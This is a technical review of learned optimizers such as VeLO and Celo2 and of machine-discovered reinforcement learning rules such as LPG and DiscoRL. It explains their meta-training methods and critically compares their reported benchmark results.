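A network that took all of a model's gradients as input would be enormous, so the DeepMind team applied one small network to each parameter separately. All parameters share the same $\phi$, but each has its own memory. With two layers of 20 units, $\phi$ contains about 5,000 numbers, however large the model is. But an LSTM of this size also stores 80 numbers in memory for each parameter, compared with two for Adam.

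The outer loop minimized the loss summed over the whole training run, averaged over randomly drawn tasks $f$:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\right]$$

The team counted the loss at every step equally. Users usually care about the final loss, but a score based only on that would give little information about the earlier steps.

In one test, the LSTM trained a network with a single hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units to recognise handwritten digits. Over 100 steps, it beat Adam and other standard optimizers with tuned learning rates by a clear margin. It kept its lead when training lasted 200 steps, and also when the network had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer. The LSTM stopped working properly when the network used ReLUs instead of sigmoids. An image classifier with convolutional layers needed two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers and one for the rest.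 Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) report in *Learning Gradient Descent* that the loss rises dramatically on runs much longer than 200 steps.

### Why long training runs are hard to learn from

Andrychowicz and colleagues found the gradient for $\phi$ by backpropagation through the inner loop. The computer treats the training run as one long calculation and works backwards from the loss to the optimizer's weights. For the loss $L_T$ after $T$ steps, the chain rule gives

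$$\frac{dL_T}{d\phi} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial \theta_T} \left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \theta_{i-1}}\right) \frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \phi}$$

This is the meta-gradient. Each term follows the effect of $\phi$ on one step $k$ through all later steps to the final loss. The product in the middle causes the trouble because it has one factor for every step in between.

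For a single parameter with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta c$, so every factor in the product is also $1 - \eta c$. If $\eta c = 0.1$, the factor is 0.9, and after 100 steps the influence of an early change has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original size. If the learning rate is slightly too high and $\eta c = 2.1$, the factor is –1.1, and the influence grows almost 14,000-fold over the same 100 steps. A tiny change in the optimizer then has a huge effect on the result, and the meta-gradient is useless as a guide.

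The usual remedy is truncation, which cuts the run into short stretches and backpropagates only within each one. Andrychowicz and colleagues used stretches of 20 steps. This keeps the product short, but the outer loop no longer accounts for any benefit or harm that appears after a stretch ends. For example, lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss at once, because the noise from small batches shrinks, but it also slows later progress, and a 20-step stretch is too short to show that.

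As another simplification, the team ignored how changing one step changes the gradients at later steps, so they didn't have to compute second derivatives. In the example above, this simplification makes every factor exactly 1, which prevents the explosion but gives the wrong meta-gradient.

### Estimating the meta-gradient from trial runs

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the inner loop. The computer adds small random changes $\delta_j$ to the optimizer's weights, runs the inner loop with each altered version, and weights each change by the resulting loss:

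$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_j}{\sigma^2}\, J(\phi + \delta_j)$$

The number of altered versions is $n$, and $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the changes. Suppose $\phi$ is a single number and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Raising $\phi$ by 0.1 gives a loss of 2.1, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 1.9. The estimate is $(2.1 \times 0.1 - 1.9 \times 0.1)/(2 \times 0.01) = 1$, which is the slope between the two trials. Despite its name, the method is a form of gradient descent and involves no breeding or competition between versions.

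Evolution strategies estimate the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, averaged over nearby settings of the optimizer's weights $\phi$. The smoothing reduces the effect of long runs' extreme sensitivity to small changes in $\phi$. The method also needs only the final score of each run, not its internal workings. However, the estimates are noisy because each trial probes one random direction among all the optimizer's weights. A large optimizer therefore needs a great many trials, and each is a complete training run.

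Persistent evolution strategies make the trials cheaper. The computer updates $\phi$ after every short stretch of training and then continues the same runs. A model's loss in the third stretch depends on the changes made to the optimizer in the first two stretches as well, so the method weights the loss by the sum of all changes so far:

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\xi_j}{\sigma^2}\, L_j$$

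Here $L_j$ is the loss of run $j$ over the current stretch, and $\xi_j$ is the sum of the random changes applied to that run since it began. Keeping this sum removes the bias toward short-term progress that ordinary truncation introduces.

### VeLO: four thousand TPU-months

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) asked in *VeLO* whether scale could fix the poor meta-generalization of learned optimizers. Google's VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer, was meant to train almost any network without tuning.

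The learned optimizer has two levels. The lower level is a network with two hidden layers of four units that computes the update to each parameter. Its inputs include running averages of the gradient over three different time spans and a running average of the squared gradient. The upper level is an LSTM with 512 units that processes one tensor at a time, usually the weight matrix of one layer. Its inputs are summary statistics, recent changes in the loss, and the fraction of training completed.

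The LSTM sets the weights of the tiny network, which then computes the parameter changes. It does this by mixing ready-made weight sets, so each tensor gets its own update rule, which can change during training. This reduces computation because the LSTM runs only for each tensor, while the tiny network runs for each parameter. A large model may have a billion parameters but only a few hundred tensors.

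For meta-training, a program generated tasks by sampling a type of model, a data set, a loss function and details such as the number of layers. The models ranged from simple image classifiers to transformers and other learned optimizers. The program also altered some tasks, for instance by rescaling weights or reducing numerical precision. It sampled fast tasks more often than slow ones to save compute.

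The outer loop used evolution strategies on complete training runs and scored each run only by its final training loss. Because tasks have losses on very different scales, the outer loop rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging. A curriculum moved from short runs on small models to longer runs on larger ones. Most inner runs lasted up to 20,000 steps, and a last phase extended this limit to 200,000. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

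VeLO was trained to minimize the loss at the end of a run, so, unlike with familiar optimizers, the loss may stay flat or even rise for part of the run and then drop steeply just before the end. VeLO also learned to increase its step sizes quickly at the start and shrink them gradually later, as in hand-written schedules. Step sizes differed by up to a factor of a million between tensors.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks similar to those in meta-training, each short enough to finish within an hour on one accelerator. Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more steps on every task to reach the loss VeLO reached. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks, and over sixteen times as many on 14%. A single run of VeLO also beat NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on more than 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 runs on each task with different settings.

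A speed-up of this kind can be large even when the difference in loss is small. For example, if Adam's loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power –0.1, a 13% lower loss counts as a fourfold speed-up. The comparison with NAdamW is more convincing because NAdamW was so heavily tuned. Both results apply to tasks similar to those used to meta-train VeLO.

On less familiar tasks the results were uneven, and Metz and colleagues describe the failures in detail:

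| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| vision transformer with 650 million parameters | worse than tuned Adam |
| language model with 100 million parameters | many runs diverged until the team added weight decay |
| language model with 8 billion parameters | unstable, and worse than untuned Adafactor |
| more than 200,000 steps | on one task, worse than shorter runs with VeLO itself |
| continuing a finished run | sudden jump in the loss if VeLO's memory was reset |
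| simulated four-legged robot | lower reward than with Adam, or no walking at all |

VeLO began to fall behind at 500 million parameters, and only a few of its meta-training tasks had models even 5% that size. So scale widened the range in which a learned optimizer works but did not remove its limits.

### An independent test of VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at default settings on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry body that runs machine learning benchmarks. The tasks were classifying images, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on ads and predicting properties of molecules. Following the MLCommons method, the researchers set a target for each task and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it.

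VeLO needs to know in advance how many steps the run will have. The researchers gave it either the number that fitted into the allowed time or 75% of that number. In the table, a speed score of 1 means that an optimizer was the fastest on all four tasks, and 0 that it never reached a target:

| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Speed score | Validation targets reached | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
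| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 1 of 4 | 0.24 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, full step count | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, 75% step count | 1 of 4 | 0.16 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |
| two forms of gradient descent with momentum | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

On ImageNet, VeLO's training loss after a fixed number of steps was 0.105, more than twice Adam's 0.047, although VeLO had been meta-trained only to reduce training loss. Oddly, VeLO had the lowest training loss on the molecule task, the only one of six MLCommons tasks on which Metz and colleagues had found it behind Adam. Results on single tasks evidently depend a lot on which optimizers are compared and on their settings.

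VeLO did best on validation examples. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it was slow. Several of the models were memorizing their training examples by the end, and VeLO completed fewer steps in the same time, so it stopped before memorization hurt its validation performance. When every optimizer got the same number of steps, VeLO's validation score fell to 0.39 with the full step count, behind Adam's 0.50, but with the shorter count it was still the highest, at 0.59. The paper's conclusion that VeLO isn't faster therefore holds for training loss but is too broad for validation.

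The researchers also dispute the claim that VeLO has no settings to tune. With the planned step count set to the full length, VeLO missed the training target for advertisements but reached the one for molecules. With the shorter count, it reached the advertisement target but missed the molecule one. The objection is fair, but the weakness is hardly specific to VeLO, since Adam's learning rate schedule in the same test also depended on a planned number of steps, which the researchers had set to 75% of the expected total.

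Four tasks are a small sample, but VeLO was meant to be useful on whatever tasks people bring to it, and the saving would have to be large and reliable to justify its meta-training.

### Celo2: four and a half GPU-hours

Celo, a learned optimizer published in 2025, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train. It did well on various small tasks but failed to generalize to large ones. Celo set its own step sizes, whereas *CELO2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) left the step size to the user and meta-trained only the rest of the optimizer.

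Celo2's network has two hidden layers of eight units and works on each parameter separately. It was meta-trained on only four tasks, in which a simple network classifies digits, clothes, house numbers or small photographs. All images were reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The inner runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and persistent evolution strategies updated the optimizer every 50 steps. The tasks were varied by multiplying the starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. The final meta-training run took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

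To update a weight matrix, the network computes a raw change $u$ for each entry. Newton–Schulz iteration, the procedure from Muon, orthogonalizes the matrix of changes to give $O(u)$. The computer then divides by the root mean square, a measure of the typical size of the entries, so that every update has the same overall size. With weight decay, the full step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{O(u)}{\text{rms}(O(u))} - \eta_t\lambda\,\theta_t$$

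The division discards whatever the network learned on tiny image tasks about how far to move, and keeps the pattern of the changes. The user chooses $\eta_t$, as with AdamW.

Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than any in its meta-training. They trained the model on about 10 tokens per parameter, half the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and the run remained stable. They write in one place that Celo2 outperformed both AdamW and VeLO, and in another that it was competitive with them. They plot the losses but don't report the final values.

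The AdamW baseline also calls for some caution. The team took AdamW's learning rates from earlier work and retuned only its weight decay. They consider this a strong baseline because the earlier searches used more compute than their own. But AdamW's learning rate was 24 times lower on the 1.3-billion-parameter model than on the 124-million-parameter model, while Celo2's was ten times lower. If the AdamW rate was too low, part of any lead Celo2 has comes from unequal tuning.

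On ImageNet, Celo2 trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times as many as in the longest run used to meta-train it. It reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. When it trained programs to play three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO plateaued at much lower scores.

### How much of Celo2 is learned?

The comparison with Muon comes close to isolating the learned part. Moudgil and colleagues set up both optimizers with the same orthogonalization, the same scaling of the steps and Adam for parameters outside the weight matrices. The only difference was the input to the orthogonalization: Muon used ordinary momentum, and Celo2 used the output of its trained network. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final losses were:

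| Optimizer | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with Muon's step scaling | 3.35588 |
| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2 with default scaling | 3.36785 |

A difference of 0.0005 is too small to mean much without repeated runs. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, so the network may speed up the earlier part of training. By the end, however, it gave almost no advantage over Muon's hand-designed update rule.

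The learned rule is still useful without orthogonalization or Adam. Celo2-base, a simpler version that omits both, also trained the 124-million-parameter model stably. It was meta-trained only on tiny images, yet it could train a language model with the user setting little more than the learning rate. Orthogonalization and Adam each improved the result, and they helped more when they were also used during meta-training.

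Dividing by the root mean square also lowered Celo2-base's loss on a language model with 30 million parameters, from 3.96 to 3.81. Adding the division only after meta-training didn't help. Leaving out the random rescaling of the starting weights had a larger effect, raising the loss to 4.42.

Those figures also show that Moudgil and colleagues did a search themselves, comparing about a dozen variants by how well each trained this small language model and keeping the best settings. If each variant took as long to meta-train as the final one, this adds around 60 GPU-hours, which is still very little. More importantly, Celo2's design was chosen partly for its performance on language modelling, even though its network's weights were learned from images alone.

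Celo2 stores four running averages per parameter, compared with two for AdamW and one for Muon. Orthogonalization makes Celo2 about 1.3 times slower than Adam, although this depends on the task. Celo2-base runs as fast as Adam.

### Giving the network more to read

All these optimizers receive a gradient already averaged over the examples in a batch. *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging discards useful information. If one example has a slope of +1 for some parameter and another has –1, the average is zero, the same as if both slopes were zero. But in the first case the examples call for opposite changes to the parameter, so an optimizer might do better to change it more cautiously. The paper proves that a network given only the average cannot reproduce certain methods based on the curvature of the loss.

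Storing a full gradient for each example would take too much memory. But in a simple layer, the gradient from one example is the outer product of two vectors that backpropagation already computes, the layer's inputs and the errors carried back to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two vectors have 2,000 entries in total, while the gradient matrix has a million. Gelberg and colleagues report that optimizers built on this idea needed up to 4.63 times fewer steps than Adam and up to 1.78 times fewer than other learned optimizers. These are the best cases from the inventors' own tests, and fewer steps do not necessarily mean less time.

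### In what sense are these rules compact?

The number of trained weights varies enormously. The table includes a small optimizer from 2022 that Moudgil and colleagues describe as the basis for both VeLO and Celo2. The counts for the other three follow from the sizes of their networks:

| Learned optimizer | Trained weights | Bits at 32 per weight |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (2016) | about 5,000 | about 160,000 |
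| small network (2022) | 197 | about 6,300 |
| VeLO (2022) | over 2 million | over 64 million |
| Celo2 (2026) | a few hundred | about 10,000 |

Celo2 is small compared with the models it trains, and the same few hundred weights can be used to train a model of any size. But it takes more bits to write down than a formula does. Nine statements in the language of the Lion search take about 110 bits, not counting the constants. Rounding Celo2's weights would narrow the gap, but nobody knows how coarsely they could be rounded before performance suffered.

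The table also leaves out all the hand-written code. Celo2 needs code for the running averages, the orthogonalization, the normalization and the Adam updates of the remaining parameters, so a full description contains nearly all of Muon plus the network. Meta-training supplied only a way of combining a dozen or more ready-made measurements of the gradient into one number.

More weights did not improve meta-generalization in these comparisons. VeLO has thousands of times as many weights as Celo2 but worked less well on large language models. Size alone may not explain this, because the two differ in many other ways, and VeLO also had the harder task of choosing its own step sizes. Within Celo2's design, though, 8 units per layer worked better on the 30-million-parameter language model than 4, 16 or 32.

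### Reading a trained optimizer

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, tried to find out what such networks do. They meta-trained a separate recurrent optimizer on each of four small problems, the largest of which was a digit classifier with about 82,000 parameters. Each optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, which were all tuned with 2,500 combinations of settings.

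To see how an optimizer responds to different gradients, researchers froze its memory and plotted the parameter change against the gradient. For gradient descent, this gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. For the learned optimizers, the line was straight in the middle and flattened out at both ends, which limited the effect of very large gradients, as does gradient clipping, a safeguard people had already invented. As the memory changed during training, the line moved up or down, as it does with momentum, or became steeper or flatter, which is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

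The momentum can be derived from the network itself. With gradients of zero, the memory settles at a resting point. Close to that point, a linear approximation describes the network well, and in suitable coordinates it splits into separate running sums:

$$v_{j,t+1} = \beta_j v_{j,t} + \alpha_j g_t + \text{constant}$$

Each sum is ordinary momentum with its own decay $\beta_j$ and learning rate $\alpha_j$. A single sum accounted for nearly all of the behavior of the optimizer for one standard test function. In some other cases, the decay matched the best value found by tuning plain momentum, and the learned optimizer performed no better than momentum.

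So meta-training produced several techniques that people had already invented, even though its search space didn't contain them as ready-made parts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found forms of learning rate adaptation that they consider new. Their analysis explains the mechanisms but doesn't produce a short program to replace the network. The linear approximation also holds only near the resting points.

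According to Metz and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues meta-trained a neural network and then distilled it into a symbolic rule in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022). In principle, this combines gradual meta-training with a result that people can read. VeLO would be much harder to distill, because its LSTM keeps changing the rule for every tensor. Metz and colleagues list working out VeLO's techniques as an open question.

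## Can machines discover rules for reinforcement learning?

VeLO and Celo2 reduce a loss that somebody has already chosen. In reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is a large part of the difficulty. A program called an agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, such as points in a video game. Nobody tells it which action would have been right, and the reward for a good move may arrive hundreds of steps later. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Most algorithms also train a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come from a given state, with distant rewards counting for less. The agent can correct these predictions before the game ends by bootstrapping, which means comparing each prediction with the reward it has just received plus its own prediction for the next state. Suppose it predicts 10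 points, scores 1, and then predicts 12 more. If a reward one step later counts for 99% of an immediate one, the new estimate for the first state is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. Temporal-difference learning moves the original prediction of 10 only a little towards 12.88, which is itself partly a guess because it includes the predicted 12.

A search for a reinforcement learning rule can leave open what the agent predicts, how it corrects its predictions, and how it uses them to change its policy. The search becomes easier as people fix more of these in advance.

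### Evolving a loss function

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a widely used algorithm that people designed. Its network $Q(s,a)$ predicts the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each step $t$, DQN forms a target from the reward $r_t$ and the best prediction for the next state, and then squares the difference:

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q'(s_{t+1}, a), \qquad \delta_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Y_t, \qquad L = \delta_t^2$$

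Here $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.99 in the example above, and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) searched for programs that compute the loss $L$ and kept the rest of the agent fixed. When the search started from scratch on simple control problems and grid worlds (small boards on which the agent moves from square to square), it rediscovered temporal-difference learning. The more useful losses came from searches that started from DQN. In one of these searches, the agents had to land a simulated spacecraft, cross a five-by-five grid among moving obstacles, and find the gap in a strip of lava.

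The simpler of the two losses that the team singled out, DQNReg, adds one term:

$$L = \delta_t^2 + k\, Q(s_t, a_t)$$

with a small positive constant $k$. Co-Reyes and colleagues report that the best programs from this search consistently had this form. The added term pushes the predicted values down. DQN tends to overestimate values, because the maximum in its target favours whichever action the network currently rates too highly. The other loss, DQNClipped, pushes a prediction down only when it exceeds $\delta_t^2 + Y_t$.

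DQNReg is even closer to DQN than it looks. The target $Y_t$ stays fixed during an update, so one can complete the square:

$$\delta_t^2 + k\,Q = \big(Q - (Y_t - \tfrac{k}{2})\big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The network therefore changes exactly as it would under DQN if every reward were smaller by $k/2$. With $k = 0.1$, this subtracts 0.05 from the reward at each step. Designers of grid worlds often penalize each step so that agents reach the goal sooner, and some of DQNReg's advantage may come from this penalty.

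Both losses worked well on other control problems, other grid worlds and Atari games. Co-Reyes and colleagues also noticed that the losses resembled methods people had proposed shortly before to counter overestimation. As with Lion, a search that started from a popular algorithm ended close to other human designs.

### Predictions without a preset meaning

The evolved losses all assume that the agent predicts future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether a search could find an alternative to the value function. The agent outputs a policy and a list of numbers, $y$, to which the researchers assign no meaning, so $y$ need not predict reward. A recurrent network, the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), determines how the policy and $y$ should change. At each time step, LPG receives the reward, whether the game has ended, the discount, the probability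 the agent gave to its action, and $y$ for the present and next states. Because LPG receives $y$ for the next state, it can learn to bootstrap if that helps.

Meta-training took place entirely in toy worlds. In one of them, the agent reads 22 bits, of which only some matter, and chooses between two actions in a chain of 5 to 30 steps that leads to a reward of +1 or –1. The team ran 960 agents in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total. LPG learned its own substitute for a value function, along with a form of bootstrapping. It could also train agents to play Atari games, which are very different from the toy worlds, although it did not match the best human-designed algorithms there.

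### From a learned function to a formula

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* that searches with very little built-in structure had not yet succeeded, and they built much more into theirs. They started from Mirror Learning, a theoretical framework that covers many algorithms, including PPO, a popular one designed by humans. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but stops rewarding the change once the probability has risen by about 20%, because larger changes can ruin a policy. The algorithms in the framework differ in their drift function, which penalizes a new policy for moving away from the old one. The theory guarantees steady improvement for any drift function that meets a few conditions, so even a poor candidate in the search gives a sound algorithm.

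Lu and colleagues meta-trained a small neural network as the drift function. They then studied the network's output and wrote a short formula with the same main features. Let $A$ be an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and let $\rho$ be its new probability divided by its old one. If $A$ is positive, the formula tells the agent to maximize

$$A + \alpha \tanh\!\left(\frac{(\rho - 1)\,A}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha = 2$$

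whenever the action has become more likely. The hyperbolic tangent rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. For $A = 1$, making the action 1.5 times as likely is worth 0.49 and making it three times as likely is worth 1.52, but no change is worth more than 2. PPO's limit for the same action is a sharp corner at 0.2. For actions that turned out worse than expected, the formula uses the logarithm of $\rho$ and a tighter constant.

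The formula and the network both reached state-of-the-art results on Brax, a simulator of robot-like bodies. This is a rare case of people turning a learned rule into a readable one without losing performance. It was possible largely because the drift function depends on just two quantities, $\rho$ and $A$, so the researchers could plot the whole function as a surface.

### How DiscoRL works

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, introduces a method called DiscoRL. The method uses the idea behind LPG with larger networks and much harder environments.

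A DiscoRL agent is a neural network that outputs a policy and a set of predictions without a preset meaning. Some of these predictions are for the current state, and others are for each possible action. The agent also predicts an ordinary value function, which the researchers defined by hand.

The update rule is a second neural network, the meta-network. It reads a stretch of the agent's experience, including the rewards, the action probabilities and the agent's own predictions. It works from the end of the stretch backwards, so its output for each moment can take later events into account. For every moment it produces a target policy $\hat\pi$ and target predictions $\hat y$. The agent's loss measures how far its outputs are from these targets:

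$$L(\theta) = D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + L_{\text{value}}(\theta)$$

The distance $D$ is zero if the two agree, and $y$ now stands for all the predictions without a preset meaning. Suppose the agent moves left with a probability of 50% and the meta-network sets a target of 70%. Backpropagation then finds the weight changes that make moving left more likely, and a standard optimizer such as Adam applies them.

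At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets are random and agents learn nothing. The predictions acquire a meaning during meta-training. If some number in $y$ happens to carry information that leads to better policy targets, the outer loop strengthens the parts of the meta-network that maintain and use it. Oh and colleagues found that the resulting predictions carried information about the near future, such as whether large rewards were coming and how random the policy's choice of actions would soon be.

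The outer loop runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and all of them learn with the same meta-network. With $\eta$ for the meta-network's weights and $J$ for the reward an agent collects, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \left(\frac{d\theta_{t+20}}{d\eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_{t+20})$$

The first factor, the effect of $\eta$ on the agent after 20 updates, comes from backpropagation through those updates, as with the LSTM optimizer of 2016. The second factor describes how a change to the agent would alter its reward. A game's score can't be differentiated with respect to the agent's actions, so Oh and colleagues estimated this factor with an actor-critic method. Training the discovered rule therefore relied on an older, human-designed reinforcement learning algorithm.

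Twenty updates are a tiny part of an agent's lifetime, which ranged from 20 million to 200 million steps. The outer loop trains on agents of all ages, so it improves the rule for both early and late training. But the truncation leaves out benefits that appear after the twenty updates, which could put slower forms of exploration at a disadvantage.

### What people built into DiscoRL

The most important help DiscoRL receives is a value function. Its agents learn values from a hand-written target based on bootstrapping, and the meta-network can build on those values. LPG had to develop a substitute for the value function, so DiscoRL, the later and stronger system, had less to discover in this respect.

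Even the numerical form of the values reflects years of human experience. As Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, sets out, the code compresses each value $x$ before the network has to predict it:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + 0.001\,x$$

A value of 10,000 becomes about 109. The network then spreads its prediction over 601 fixed points between −300 and 300. This lets the same agent handle games that award single points and games that award thousands.

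Luo also describes a memory that persists throughout an agent's life. One recurrent network in the rule processes the stretches of experience, and another, with 128 units, passes information from each update to the next. The rule can therefore behave differently late in training, much as VeLO changes its step sizes during a run.

The whole meta-network has 754,778 parameters in *disco-103*, a community version of the released rule, according to Asystemoffields. At 32 bits each, they take up about 24 million bits, less than half as many as VeLO needs but over two thousand times as many as Celo2. Meta-training took 2,048 TPU cores 60 hours, or about 170 core-months, compared with roughly 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO, though the chips differ.

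### Scores on Atari and beyond

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with it scored 13.86, higher than with any earlier rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's performance.

The Atari agents started from scratch, but the rule had been shaped by these same games, so the score doesn't test meta-generalization. The stronger evidence comes from games that had no part in the discovery:

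| Benchmark | What the agent faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGen | 16 games with randomly generated levels | Disco57 beat the published methods, including PPO |
| NetHack | a dungeon game with very long episodes | Disco57 would have come third in a 2021 competition |
| Crafter | survival in a small two-dimensional world | Disco57 was competitive, and Disco103 reached human level |
| Sokoban | pushing boxes in a maze | Disco103 came close to the best known method |

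Disco103 came from a second discovery run with 103 environments. The team added ProcGen's 16 games and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the Atari games, so ProcGen is an unseen benchmark only for Disco57. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better elsewhere. Using more kinds of environment produced a more general rule, as using more tasks did in Chalmers's 1990 experiment, but the larger run also used more compute, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

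Another experiment better isolates the role of the environments. The team ran the same discovery process on grid worlds like those used for LPG, and the resulting rule performed much worse than Disco57 on Atari. Simple environments evidently lack some of the problems a good rule has to solve. The kind of experience probably matters more than the amount. Gaspard (2026) calculates in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps, only three or four times as many as LPG used.

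The tests used few random seeds, so small differences between DiscoRL and competing methods on single benchmarks are uncertain. Each rule also came from a single compute-intensive discovery run, and nobody knows how much the results would vary if the run were repeated with different starting weights.

### A small independent discovery run

Gaspard repeated DiscoRL's discovery procedure on a tiny budget with a different source of games. He wanted to know whether neural networks with random weights could serve as training environments, since a computer can produce any number of them.

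In each generated game, the state consists of 32 numbers, and a random network computes the next state from the current state and which of four actions the agent takes. A second random network assigns an action to every state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes a different one. A third network adds or subtracts up to half a point depending on the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a version of DQN learned to beat simple strategies such as always taking the same action, and chose 16 of them for discovery.

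The whole run comprised 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57 needed, and took some 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard then trained new agents on six games that people had designed. The table gives their average scores after 4 million steps, with five agents per entry:

| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | –499 | –227 | –97 | –82 |
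| LunarLander | –185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The new rule beat its untrained version on all six games and on all 20 generated games in the tests, four of which were not used in the discovery. So the procedure works outside DeepMind and on very different environments. However, DQN did better on 25 of the 26 games, and a single run can't show whether more meta-training would close the gap.

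Disco103 also did worse than DQN on four of the six games, and its agents barely learned Breakout, although Breakout was among the games used to discover it. The test was far from Disco103's usual conditions, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game console's 128 bytes of memory instead of its images. They also trained for only 4 million steps, a fiftieth of the longest lifetimes used in the discovery. The result is so only weak evidence against the score on Atari, but it suggests that Disco103 isn't a good default for small agents with little time to learn.

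The five agents in one cell of the table could also score very differently. With Gaspard's rule, three agents scored between 271 and 284 on Space Invaders, while the other two scored 19 and 34. A test with only two or three seeds might have missed one of these groups.

### What the released rule does with its memory

Luo used the released Disco103 unchanged to test what its lifelong memory contributes. Agents learned Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, with all rewards multiplied by one of seven constants between 0.001 and 1,000. With the memory intact, the agents learned the game well at every scale. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned it well only when the constant was 1 or more. The memory evidently helps the rule adjust to tiny rewards. On a simplified version of Breakout, however, the agents handled different scales just as well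 without it.

In another experiment, Luo reversed the effect of the actions halfway through training. Agents trained with Disco103 recovered much better than those trained with DQN, but this advantage came from a setting unrelated to the discovered rule. DQN learns from a store of past experience, and its store was over three times as large as Disco103's, so it kept learning from outdated examples. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103, and when Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the change, DQN recovered clearly better.

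Luo also tested exploration with DeepSea, a puzzle in which only one long sequence of moves leads to the reward. Disco103 solved it reliably up to a depth of 12, the same as the older algorithms DQN and A2C. One possible explanation is that the outer loop has a lookahead of only 20 updates.

Luo didn't reproduce the Atari results. All 30 runs on the game Pong stayed close to the lowest possible score, and after a million steps the first layer of the agent's network no longer responded to test images. This looks like a fault in the agent's set-up, so the runs are weak evidence for or against the rule.

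### Learning beside other learners

DiscoRL's training environments contain no other agents that learn. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, on tasks where a teammate learns at the same time. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO averaged 18.5 points with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, and blocked or bumped into them less than half as often as the MAPPO agents did.

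That is less of a success than it sounds, because Disco103 seems only to have got worse by less than MAPPO did. Luo and Li also measured how each agent's score with the same unfamiliar partners changed over training, and their figures imply that both scores fell, MAPPO's by 9.8 points and Disco103's by about 3.4. They present their findings as five "laws", but a few simulated tasks are limited evidence for such general claims.

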